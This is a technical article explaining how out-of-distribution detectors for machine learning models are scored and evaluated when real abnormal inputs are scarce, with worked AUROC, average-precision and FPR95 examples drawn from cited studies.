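# Evaluating out-of-distribution detectors when real out-of-distribution data is scarce

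## Out-of-distribution scores and the shortage of real abnormal inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input to a machine learning model. The score is meant to be high when the input differs from the model's training data. Detectors are needed because most models produce an output for any input. A classifier trained to recognize ten kinds of object will assign a photograph of anything to one of the ten, often with high confidence. Engineers need abnormal inputs to measure how well a detector works, but they often have few or none where detection matters most. They have to test with substitutes, and they disagree about which ones to use.

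A hospital model might estimate, from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care, how likely the patient is to die in hospital. If one of the devices feeding it changes scale, a value can arrive ten times too large. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) simulated this fault on two large sets of American hospital records. It multiplied one randomly chosen feature out of 588 by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 across all the test patients, and repeated this with a hundred different features. Larger factors should make the corrupted records easier to detect, but most of the neural networks became more confident as the factor grew, until their uncertainty was worse than chance at separating corrupted records from clean ones. The problem did not show in their performance on clean records, where most of the networks ranked a patient who died above one who survived about 84% of the time.

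Those results are from 2020, but sensor data is still difficult for detectors. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) ran detectors on several datasets of multi-channel time series and found that most of the leading methods performed poorly. Methods that model a network's internal features looked more promising.

### From a score to an alarm

An in-distribution (ID) input is of the kind the model learned to handle in training, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is of a kind the training data does not cover. The problem is usually formalized with two probability distributions, D_in and D_out. Training examples come only from D_in. In use, a share α of inputs comes from D_out and the rest from D_in, and the detector has to distinguish them without any prior examples from D_out.

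The detector computes an OOD score s(x) for each input x and raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold λ. Published scores are often high for normal inputs instead, and these need only be negated. An alarm can send the input to a person or switch the system to a more cautious mode. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) describes the detector as a gate, with a reliable pipeline checking whether it can process an input before using the model's prediction.

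Engineers can set the threshold λ without abnormal data, typically by choosing it so that a large share of ID inputs, say 95%, passes without an alarm. With a thousand normal readings a day, that means about fifty false alarms. But they need OOD inputs to measure how many the detector misses at that threshold, and to compute the summary metrics that researchers publish, such as AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input.

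### Five ways to compute the score

The oldest of the common scores for neural classifiers is based on the classifier's largest class probability. A classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated a low maximum probability as a sign of an abnormal input, so that s(x) = −maxⱼ p(j | x). This probability is a poor measure of confidence by itself. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the maximum probability averaged 91%. But real digits tended to get still higher values, so the score separated the two fairly well (an AUROC of 90%).

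The energy score uses the same logits fⱼ(x) without normalising them: E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x). Adding a constant to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities, so maximum softmax probability doesn't reflect the logits' overall size, while energy does. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an ID photograph and an OOD one have softmax values of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

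The Mahalanobis distance score uses a network's features, the vector z that it computes from an input just before the logits. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) fits a Gaussian distribution to the training features of each class, with a separate mean μⱼ for each class and one covariance matrix S shared by all classes. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from z to the nearest class mean, minⱼ (z − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μⱼ). A deviation from the mean raises this distance more in directions where the training features vary little within classes than in directions where they vary a lot.

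Nearest-neighbour distance does not assume that features follow a Gaussian distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and found that it did not hold for real features. They scale each feature vector to length one and score an input by its distance to the k-th closest training example, with k = 50 in one of their main experiments.

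A density model needs no classifier. It learns a probability density p(x) over the inputs and scores each input by −log p(x), so that improbable inputs score high. Bishop proposed this in 1994, as *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) recounts. The method failed on images when models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, assigned higher likelihood to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 itself. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concluded that likelihood alone cannot identify the training set or inputs like it. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reports the same failure on genetic sequences, where the share of the letters G and C in a sequence distorted its likelihood. Models that assign high likelihood to house numbers still never generate them. *A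 Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) explains that a density can be very high over a region so thin that the region holds almost no probability, so samples practically never land there.

### New objects, bad recordings, and how far away they are

Researchers distinguish between semantic shift, where new classes appear, and covariate shift, where the inputs change but the classes stay the same. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses driving as an example. For a model that has only seen city streets, a kangaroo is a semantic shift and a car in unfamiliar weather is a covariate shift. The survey uses the term OOD detection mainly for new classes, which is too narrow for hospitals. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists sources of shift that include blurred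 or overexposed images and changes in how a site acquires its scans, as well as diseases the model has never seen.

When an input is degraded, it can be unclear whether a detector should flag it. A model with no kangaroo class cannot classify a kangaroo correctly, but it may still classify a slightly blurred car correctly, and an alarm may then be unnecessary. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) tests detectors in two ways on photographs with added blur, noise, snow or brightness. In one test, the detector should flag every corrupted image. In the other, it has to separate corrupted images that the model misclassifies from normal images that the model classifies correctly. A detector can do well on one test and badly on the other, so an evaluator has to decide whether it is meant to detect corruption or the misclassifications it causes.

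An OOD input's distance from the ID data matters as much as its kind. Far OOD inputs plainly differ from ID inputs, while near OOD inputs closely resemble them. Sun and colleagues tested a version of their nearest-neighbour detector with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. It accepted 2% of the house numbers and 39% of the images from CIFAR-100, whose classes are different but related (it has pickup trucks where CIFAR-10 has trucks and automobiles). Near OOD inputs were also harder to detect in text. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a grammatical tagger on newspaper text and got an AUROC of 80% for tweets but only 61% for weblogs, which read more like newspapers (guessing gives 50%). In the intensive-care records, detectors could pick out newborns when training had excluded them, but failed on subtler groups such as patients with epilepsy or thyroid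 disorders.

The line between near and far out-of-distribution inputs is a judgement, and some medical papers use "near" and "far" as names for types of shift. Still, a detector's published score means little unless readers know how far its test inputs were from the training data.

### Why real abnormal inputs are scarce

Faults are rare because people work to prevent them. If one recording in 100,000 is faulty, an engineer has to go through ten million to find a hundred faulty ones. Even ordinary subgroups can have too few examples. Ulmer and colleagues used two hospital collections in their study. One contributed 38,072 intensive-care stays but had too few newborns who met their criteria, so they ran the newborn test only on the other.

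Engineers can collect abnormal inputs by deliberately causing faults in a cheap sensor on a bench, but no one would let a ventilator fail on a patient to collect test data. Some abnormal inputs also don't exist yet when a model goes into service. For example, a hospital model built before 2020 could not have been trained or tested on data from COVID-19 patients.

Abnormal inputs are also hard to label. *From Pixel Understanding to Semantic Insight*, a review of detection with sensor data, observes that severe faults, subtle defects and rare lesions tend to be weakly annotated and hard to list completely. Most people can see that a photograph of a house number does not belong among photographs of animals and vehicles, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Time-Series Domain* (2022) points out that the same judgement is hard to make about a time series. Ulmer and colleagues needed medical professionals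 just to choose which patient groups were worth testing.

The shortage also makes detectors harder to tune before anyone tests them. *Detect, Reject, Correct* (2020) describes a robot that checks its camera, depth and force readings for corruption. Its designers chose the alarm thresholds by how well they caught corrupted examples in a validation set. Lee and colleagues objected to a rival detector because its settings depended on OOD samples that engineers often cannot get in advance. Once a fault is common enough to collect in quantity, it makes sense to train the model on it, and the fault is then no longer OOD.

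### Why the test set is an assumption

No detector can work well against every kind of abnormal input, so the choice of test set matters. A detector that lets normal inputs pass must accept some region of the input space, and if a fault produces inputs in that region, the detector misses all of them.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that ID data alone does not in general determine the boundary between normal and abnormal inputs, even when the two never overlap and there is no fixed limit on the number of training examples. Any finite sample fits infinitely many pairs of ID and OOD distributions. A point that lies between the training examples may be normal under one pair and abnormal under another, and ID data alone cannot show which pair is the true one.

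Garov and Chaudhuri get a positive result by assuming that every OOD input lies more than some distance τ from every ID input. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarm rate falls toward zero as the training set grows. This assumption is a precise version of far OOD, and it helps explain why detectors do reasonably well in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may succeed because real data and the usual benchmarks have convenient properties of this sort. But the detector needs a value for τ, and choosing one requires some knowledge of how different future faults will be from ID inputs.

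Zhang (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering density models. If the true distribution of future faults, D_out, were known, the natural score would be the input's density under D_out divided by its density under D_in. Zhang argues that several successful detectors compute such a ratio, using a second dataset in place of D_out, and differ mainly in how their designers built that dataset. A test set also stands in for D_out, and the choice of test set can determine which detector scores best. The figures below, from Sun and colleagues' experiments on one CIFAR-10 classifier, give the share of OOD images that each detector accepted when its threshold accepted 95% of ID images, so lower is better.

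| Score | House numbers (SVHN) | Photographs of scenes (Places365) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 60% | 62% |
| Energy | 54% | 43% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9% | 84% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 28% | 48% |

An engineer who tested only on house numbers would choose Mahalanobis distance and then miss five in six scene photographs. Without real faults to test on, an engineer has to guess which abnormal inputs will appear, and each column represents one such guess.

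Researchers make up for the shortage of real abnormal inputs in three ways. Some corrupt real in-distribution (ID) inputs with specified noise or with faults that an expert describes, so that they know exactly what is wrong with each input and how severe it is. Others sample abnormal inputs from a generative model, hoping for realistic variety that nobody would have thought to specify. The rest distrust manufactured inputs, so they leave a real class, patient group or operating condition out of training and test the detector on that data, which is real but new to it.

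## AUROC, precision-recall and error rates at a fixed threshold

Testing a detector with any stand-in for real faults produces two lists of scores, one for ID inputs and one for OOD inputs, which a metric reduces to a single number. The usual metrics can rank two detectors differently. Some also change with the number of OOD inputs in the test, which is a problem when the tester made those inputs, because their number is then arbitrary.

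### Right and wrong alarms

At a given threshold, with OOD inputs as the positive class, true positives (TP) are OOD inputs that raise an alarm and false negatives (FN) are OOD inputs that slip through. False positives (FP) are ID inputs that raise an alarm, and true negatives (TN) are ID inputs that pass. Nearly every published metric comes from three ratios of these counts:

- The true positive rate, or recall, is TPR = TP / (TP + FN), the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches.
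- The false positive rate, or false alarm rate, is FPR = FP / (FP + TN), the share of ID inputs that raise an alarm.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right.

TPR depends only on the OOD list and FPR only on the ID list, so adding more ID inputs of the same kind changes neither, apart from chance variation. Precision and accuracy (the share of all inputs that the detector gets right) depend on both lists. Accuracy is nearly useless when OOD inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate.

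### AUROC and average precision worked by hand

Suppose a detector gives five ID inputs the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and four OOD inputs the scores 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold falls from above the highest score to below the lowest. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting half:

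AUROC = P(s_out > s_in) + ½ P(s_out = s_in)

You can compute AUROC without a curve by comparing every OOD input with every ID input, which here gives 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The OOD input at 0.35 scores higher than three ID inputs, the one at 0.5 scores higher than four, and the other two score higher than all five. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 17 pairs, and AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85. If the lowest OOD score had been 0.4, it would have tied with one ID input. A tie counts as half, so AUROC would have been 17.5/20.

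*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) describes three ways to draw the curve through a group of tied scores: positives first, negatives first, or a straight line that averages the two. ROC software normally uses the average or the pessimistic version, which puts negatives first. A detector that gives every input the same score would get an AUROC of 1, 0 or 0.5 under the three rules, and only 0.5 makes sense. Ties can occur in practice because softmax probabilities very close to one round to exactly 1.0 on a computer.

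The precision-recall (PR) curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds. Average precision (AP) summarizes it by adding up the precision at each threshold, multiplied by the step in recall since the previous one:

AP = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ

Here k runs through the distinct scores from highest to lowest. For the nine inputs above, the sum goes as follows.

| Score | Input | Recall so far | Precision so far | Contribution to AP |
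|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | OOD | 1/4 | 1/1 | ¼ × 1 |
| 0.7 | OOD | 2/4 | 2/2 | ¼ × 1 |
| 0.6 | ID | 2/4 | 2/3 | none |
| 0.5 | OOD | 3/4 | 3/4 | ¼ × 0.75 |
| 0.4 | ID | 3/4 | 3/5 | none |
| 0.35 | OOD | 4/4 | 4/6 | ¼ × 0.67 |

The remaining ID inputs don't change the average precision (AP) because recall has already reached one. AP is about 0.85, which is close to the AUROC only by coincidence.

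Many papers report the area under the PR curve as AUPR or AUPRC, and not all of them compute it with this sum. Some join the points with straight lines, which Davis and Goadrich (2006) showed to be a mistake in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*. In their example, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one threshold yields 5 true and 5 false alarms, and a lower one yields 10 true and 30 false alarms. Each extra true alarm between the two thresholds therefore comes with five false ones. The first lowers precision from 0.50 to 6/16, or 0.375, whereas a straight line would put it at 0.45. In a more extreme case, with 433 positives, 56,164 negatives and one known point near the start of the curve, the correct area is 0.031 and the straight line gives 0.50. The error is worst when neighbouring points lie far apart, as they do when a test has only a handful of OOD inputs.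 The AP sum avoids this error because it does not join the points with straight lines.

### Prevalence changes AP and leaves AUROC alone

If we replace each ID input in the example with ten copies, the detector and its scores don't change. The OOD input ranks higher in 170 of the 200 pairs, so AUROC is still 0.85. But each original ID input that outranks an OOD input now counts as ten false alarms. The precision values in the sum become 1, 1, 3/13 and 4/24, and AP falls from 0.85 to about 0.60.

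What changed is the prevalence π, the share of OOD inputs among all inputs. For a detector with a given TPR and FPR at its threshold,

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Suppose a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of ID inputs. If half the inputs are OOD, its precision, the fraction of its alarms that are correct, is 0.95. Precision falls to 0.79 if one input in six is OOD, and to about 0.02 if one in a thousand is, which means roughly fifty false alarms for every correct one. A nurse or plant operator who gets mostly false alarms will soon start ignoring them all.

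Whether an AP is bad also depends on prevalence. Saito and Rehmsmeier point out that a detector that scores inputs at random has an AUROC of 0.5 on any test set, while the area under its PR curve equals the prevalence. An AP of 0.30 is therefore worse than random when half the test inputs are OOD, but 300 times the random baseline when one in a thousand is.

The AP on a synthetic test set therefore depends on the prevalence that the tester chose. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reports using one OOD input for every five ID inputs in all its experiments. At that ratio, the maximum softmax probability of a CIFAR-10 classifier had an average AUROC of 89.3% and an AUPR of 59.2%. If the test had one OOD input per thousand and the inputs were of the same kinds, the AUROC would stay the same but the AUPR would change. Readers who want to compare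 this AUPR with one from another paper therefore have to check that paper's ratio first.

Fortunately the correction is simple. An engineer who has measured TPR and FPR can put them into the formula above with the prevalence expected in use. If a paper gives only the precision p and the test prevalence, it is easier to work with odds:

p / (1 − p) = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR]

The first factor depends on the test set and the second on the detector, so the engineer can convert precision from one prevalence to another. At a prevalence of one in six, a precision of 0.79 means the odds that an alarm is correct are 3.8 to 1. The odds of an OOD input were 1 to 5 in the test and will be 1 to 999 in use. Dividing 3.8 by the test odds and multiplying by the odds in use gives 3.8 × 5/999, or about 0.019, which is again a precision of about 0.02.

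A similar correction for AP counts each ID input w times in the sum, where w is the expected ratio of ID to OOD inputs divided by the ratio in the test set. The tenfold copying above was this correction with w = 10.

Copying ID inputs to simulate a lower prevalence has a limit. If we push the worked example to a prevalence of one in a thousand, AP falls only to 0.50, because two of the four OOD inputs outrank every ID input, and the copies rank no higher than the originals. With five ID inputs, the smallest nonzero false alarm rate we can measure is 20%. At this prevalence and 95% detection, half the alarms are right only if the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, and checking that takes many thousands of ID inputs.

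ID inputs are usually plentiful enough to estimate the FPR. The TPR is harder to estimate because the correction assumes that real faults will score like the OOD inputs in the test. If they score lower, the TPR in the formula is too high, and changing π does not fix it.

### Which class is positive, and scores that run backwards

Some papers treat ID inputs as the positive class. This doesn't change AUROC as long as the scores also change sign, because the same pairs of ID and OOD inputs are ranked correctly. It does affect AP, so careful researchers report both AUPR-out, with OOD inputs positive, and AUPR-in, with ID inputs positive.

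In the worked example, AUPR-out is 0.85 and AUPR-in is 0.90. After the tenfold copying, AUPR-out drops to 0.60, while AUPR-in rises to 0.99 because ID inputs are so common that almost anything the detector accepts is ID. A mediocre detector can therefore score very well on AUPR-in if the ID test set is large. A result labeled only "AUPR" can't be interpreted without knowing which of the two it is.

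Forgetting to change the sign is a different error, and it turns an AUROC of 0.85 into 0.15. An AUROC far below 0.5 is always worth checking, because random scores do not produce one on a reasonably large test set. Often someone has passed a confidence score to the software as an OOD score.

Detectors sometimes score OOD images as more in-distribution than ID images, which gives an AUROC below 50%. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on medical images, including frames from gallbladder operations that a classifier had learned to sort by surgical instrument. In the test with those frames, the energy score had an AUROC of 40% for near OOD images and 34% for far ones, largely because the classifier was more confident on OOD images. Its average probability was 79% when it labelled an ID image as a grasper and 94% when it gave the same label to instruments from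 a robotic surgery data set.

Flipping such a score would give an AUROC of 60%, but the tester only knows which way to flip after seeing the OOD test data, and the direction may differ between kinds of OOD input. The detector ODIN, which slightly perturbs each input and flattens the softmax probabilities before taking the largest one, had an AUROC of 42% on the near OOD surgical images and 72% on the far ones. Flipping its score would raise the first figure to 58% and lower the second to 28%.

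### Two different numbers called FPR95

Most papers also report an error rate at a fixed threshold, because this is closer to how people use a detector than an area over all thresholds. The metric is usually the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, called FPR95 or FPR@95. Papers differ in which class they treat as positive, so FPR95 can mean two different quantities.

When OOD inputs are the positives, FPR95 is the fraction of ID inputs that raise a false alarm at the threshold that detects 95% of OOD inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues use this definition. When ID inputs are the positives, FPR95 is the fraction of OOD inputs that the detector misses at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. The figures from Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour experiments in the previous section use this second definition.

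Both can be read off the worked example, although with so few inputs "95%" has to mean all of them. To catch all four OOD inputs, the threshold must be just under 0.35, and two of the five ID inputs then raise an alarm (40%). To let all five ID inputs pass, the threshold must be 0.6, and two of the four OOD inputs then get through (50%).

The gap can be much larger, and it can reverse a comparison. In a simulation, Saito and Rehmsmeier drew scores for two imaginary classifiers from simple distributions on the range from 0 to 1. They designed one for good early retrieval, meaning that many positives sit at the very top of the ranking. Its negatives cluster near zero and its positives spread evenly over the whole range. The other has poor early retrieval, with positives near one and evenly spread negatives. Reading positives as OOD inputs, the metrics that follow from those distributions are:

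| Metric | Good early retrieval | Poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AP, one ID input per OOD input | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| AP, ten ID inputs per OOD input | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| False alarm rate at 95% detection | 81% | 53% |
| Miss rate at 95% acceptance | 53% | 81% |

The two versions of FPR95 rank the two detectors in opposite order. Two papers that used different versions would therefore recommend different detectors, and both would report the result as FPR95.

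Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found this mismatch in the literature. By their reading, the FPR@95 in OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark for image classifiers, was a different metric from the FPR@95 in the paper that introduced ViM, a detector that people rank with OpenOOD. Some papers don't state which class is positive.

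The confusion has continued despite their warning. Gutbrod and colleagues define OOD inputs as positive but describe FPR@95 as the false positive rate when 95% of ID data is correctly classified. Taken literally, that rate is 5% for every detector. They must have meant one of the two quantities above, but the description alone doesn't show which.

The two rates also need different data. The tester can set the threshold for the miss rate at 95% acceptance from ID inputs alone. Setting the threshold for the false alarm rate at 95% detection requires OOD inputs, so a benchmark with five OOD data sets usually has five thresholds. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to this because a deployed detector has only one. They want each evaluation to use a single threshold for all its OOD sets, chosen from ID data or from a separate OOD validation set. This seems right to me as a rule for reporting,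 and it adds no work.

### Does precision-recall suit rare events better?

The argument for precision-recall curves starts with the number of false alarms. Saito and Rehmsmeier consider a classifier with poor early retrieval, at the threshold where it finds half of the positives. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, it raises about 160 false alarms along with 500 true ones, which most people would accept. With the same 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, it raises about 1,600 false alarms. The ROC curve is the same in both cases, but precision drops from about 75% to 25%. They argue that readers misjudge ROC curves on imbalanced data because a false positive rate of 16% sounds small.

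They also found real cases where the two areas favour different tools. They tested five programs that search for microRNA genes on data from a nematode worm, with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPR of only 0.054. MiRFinder had the best AUPR, 0.106, with an AUROC of 0.772. A biologist who can check only the top few dozen candidates in the laboratory would probably prefer MiRFinder, but choosing by AUROC would have led to RNAmicro.

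Davis and Goadrich proved that, on a fixed data set, one detector's curve lies on or above another's everywhere in ROC space exactly when it does so in PR space. Each point on the ROC curve corresponds to one point on the PR curve (as long as recall is above zero), because both come from the same four counts. At equal recall, two detectors have caught the same number of positives, so the one with fewer false positives has both the lower FPR and the higher precision. ROC and PR comparisons can therefore conflict only when the detectors' curves cross.

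AUROC and AUPR can rank two detectors differently only if the detectors' ROC curves cross. Davis and Goadrich constructed such a pair of curves with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. The first curve has an AUROC of 0.813. Its AUPR is 0.514 because over half the positives rank at the very top. The second has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but a much lower AUPR, 0.038.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, deny that imbalance is a reason to prefer the area under the PR curve. Their argument begins by writing both areas as averages over the same thresholds. Let t be the score of a random OOD input. Then

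AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(t) / P(s > t)]

The firing rate, P(s > t), is the share of all inputs that score above t. Prevalence in the second formula is the same for every detector on a given test set, so the remaining difference is the division by the firing rate. Few inputs score above a high threshold, so this division gives false alarms near the top of the ranking much more weight in AUPRC than those further down, while AUROC weights them all equally.

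McDermott and colleagues then consider the smallest possible improvement, swapping an OOD input with the ID input ranked just above it. The worked example has two pairs that could be swapped this way. The OOD input at 0.5 sits just below the ID input at 0.6, and the OOD input at 0.35 sits just below the ID input at 0.4. Swapping either pair raises AUROC to 18/20, or 0.90, but AP rises from 0.854 to 0.917 with the higher pair and only to 0.888 with the lower one. They proved that, in general, every such swap raises AUROC by the same amount but raises AP more when the pair is ranked higher.

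The choice between AUROC and AUPRC should therefore depend on which mistakes are more serious. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than false negatives, as when chemists pick a few molecules for expensive experiments. They recommend AUROC when nobody yet knows how people will use the model, and also when false negatives are serious, as in cancer screening. A model is most likely to miss the positives with low scores, and AUPRC gives those the least weight.

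They also object to AUPRC on grounds of fairness. They considered two groups of patients, with positives common in the first and very rare in the second. They proved that, under certain conditions, including well-calibrated scores for the second group, the correction that raises AUPRC most almost always lies within the first group. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, choosing models by AUPRC favoured the group with more positives, and in one version it made the ranking worse for the other group. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking for both groups together. Results on four real data sets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and the effect grew as the prevalences diverged. The analogue in OOD detection would be two hospitals that share a detector, one of which has older and less reliable sensors. A developer who tunes the detector by AP may mostly be tuning it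 for that hospital.

Many researchers still believe that AUPRC is better than AUROC when classes are imbalanced. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that assert this, 167 of them without a citation. The others most often cited Davis and Goadrich, who argued only that the PR *curve* is more informative on skewed data. Readers can use the curve to look up the precision at the recall they need, but the area averages precision over all levels of recall, including ones they may never use.

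That distinction resolves much of the dispute. In the table of simulated detectors, the one with good early retrieval has a much higher AP than its rival. But if the system has to catch 95% of faults and there are ten ID inputs per OOD input, that detector's precision at the corresponding point on the PR curve is about 10%, while its rival's is about 15%.

AUROC doesn't help here either, since it is 0.80 for both detectors. McDermott and colleagues advise using AUROC when misses are especially harmful. It is a better choice than AUPRC in that setting, but it gives no extra weight to the low-scoring faults that matter there. The false alarm rate at 95% detection ranks the two detectors correctly. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that an operator needs to know the precision, which is best computed at the intended threshold for the expected prevalence. AUROC is safer than AUPRC for ranking detectors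 before anyone knows the threshold, mainly because it doesn't depend on how many OOD inputs the tester made. However, an AUROC over a mixture of OOD types does depend on their proportions.

### Should a metric reward a wide gap between scores?

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues have a different complaint, that all the metrics so far ignore how widely a detector separates ID scores from OOD scores. AUROC, for example, depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gives every ID input a score near 0 and every OOD input a score near 1 has an AUROC of 1, and so does a detector whose two groups of scores are separated by only a tiny gap. Most engineers would rather deploy the first, because a small error in the threshold would make the second misclassify many inputs.

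They propose the area under the threshold curve, AUTC. It requires scores between 0 and 1. For each threshold t in that range, one computes the false alarm rate FPR(t) and the miss rate FNR(t), which is 1 − TPR(t). AUTC is the average of the areas under these two curves:

AUTC = ½ (∫ FPR(t) dt + ∫ FNR(t) dt), with both integrals from 0 to 1

Lower values are better. A detector that scores every ID input 0 and every OOD input 1 gets a value of 0, and one whose scores carry no information gets 0.5.

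The definition simplifies in a way that makes the metric easier to judge. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the false alarm curve is just the mean ID score, and the area under the miss curve is one minus the mean OOD score. Therefore

AUTC = ½ (1 − (mean OOD score − mean ID score))

In the worked example, the means are 0.6125 and 0.32, and AUTC is about 0.35. AUTC measures the distance between the two means and does not directly account for how much the groups overlap.

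This makes AUTC sensitive to changes that have no effect on detection. If the tester halves every score and the threshold, the detector raises the same alarms, but AUTC worsens from 0.35 to 0.43. Passing the scores through a steep S-shaped function centred on 0.45 pushes them towards 0 or 1 without changing their order, and AUTC improves to about 0.23. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list this sensitivity among the metric's limitations. It is a serious one because anybody can apply such a function to a finished detector. Scores without an upper limit, such as Mahalanobis distance, also need rescaling first. If the tester divides them by the largest score in the test, one grossly corrupted input can squeeze all the others together near zero.

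Their own experiment can be used to test whether AUTC picks the better detector. They compared ODIN with SNGP, a network designed to account for how far an input is from its training data, using CIFAR-10 as ID data. The last two columns give the share of OOD images that each detector missed at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ID images.

| OOD images | AUTC, ODIN | AUTC, SNGP | AUROC, ODIN | AUROC, SNGP | Missed, ODIN | Missed, SNGP |
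|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 33.6% | 26.4% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| LSUN | 35.2% | 16.1% | 97.9% | 99.1% | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| SVHN | 40.4% | 18.3% | 89.9% | 99.1% | 50.9% | 5.0% |

AUTC ranks SNGP above ODIN on all three sets. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, that is the wrong choice at this threshold, since SNGP misses more than three times as many OOD images as ODIN. AUROC ranks the detector with fewer misses higher on all three sets. The results published with the AUTC proposal therefore support AUROC, though two detectors and three data sets are not much evidence.

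Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also note that when they moved from this threshold to one chosen on CIFAR-100 images, the miss rate changed most on the sets with the highest AUTC. It fell from 51% to 17% on SVHN for ODIN, and from 14% to 3% on Tiny ImageNet for SNGP. This fits their claim that poor separation makes a detector sensitive to its threshold. But each detector also had its lowest AUROC on those sets, so AUROC alone would have been enough to identify them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave to future work whether wider separation makes detection more robust.

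If the OOD inputs are so extreme that several detectors reach an AUROC of 1, the test is too easy for the order of the scores to distinguish the detectors. It is then reasonable to look at the gap between each detector's ID and OOD scores. A plot of both error rates against the threshold shows this gap directly. Any single number for the gap should at least be relative to the spread of the ID scores, so that rescaling the scores cannot change it.

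### What benchmarks have reported since 2025

AUROC is still the main metric. Gutbrod and colleagues rank their 24 detectors by it, following the conventions of *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), which compares nearly 40 methods on a large collection of photographs. They also report FPR@95 and the harmonic mean of AUPR-in and AUPR-out, which they describe as a balanced metric. Combining the two reduces the effect of prevalence but doesn't remove it. In the worked example, copying the ID inputs ten times lowers the harmonic mean from 0.88 to 0.75.

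The choice of metric hardly mattered for the best detectors in their tests. On near OOD images, averaged over the three medical benchmarks, the top six methods are the same and in the same order by AUROC, the harmonic mean and FPR@95. The rankings first differ at seventh place, which goes to RMDS by AUROC (63.9% against 61.3% for fDBD) and to fDBD by the other two metrics. This is roughly what Davis and Goadrich's theorem would suggest. When one detector is much better than another, its curve tends to be higher everywhere, so the metrics give the same ranking. The rankings differ when detectors perform similarly, which is also when a small or unrepresentative test set is most likely to change the order.

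*Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of detectors for networks of linked data such as payment records or molecules, separates three questions more clearly: how well a detector ranks OOD inputs, how well it rejects them while keeping most ID inputs, and how accurate the underlying classifier is. The simulated detectors above have equal AUROCs but very different error rates, which illustrates why the first two questions need separate numbers.

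In object detection, the standard metrics can leave out the most dangerous failures. An object detector draws boxes around the things it recognizes in an image, and the OOD detector then scores each box. If a camel stands in the road and the model draws no box around it, the OOD detector has nothing to score. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, checked how often this happened in the field's usual benchmark. For one model trained on driving scenes, 59% of the images in one OOD set produced no boxes, so the AUROC covered only the remaining 41%.

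Montoya and colleagues keep AUROC and FPR95 and add metrics based on the labelled unknown objects instead of the model's boxes. Unknown recall is the share of those objects that the system finds and flags as unknown. Unknown precision and AP are defined similarly, and a normalized open-set error gives the share of unknown objects that the system assigns to a known class. AUROC can also leave out failures in any system that filters its inputs before they reach the detector. If a hospital's software discards records with missing values, for example, records blanked by a sensor fault never reach the detector and don't lower its AUROC.

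## Testing with noise and expert-designed perturbations

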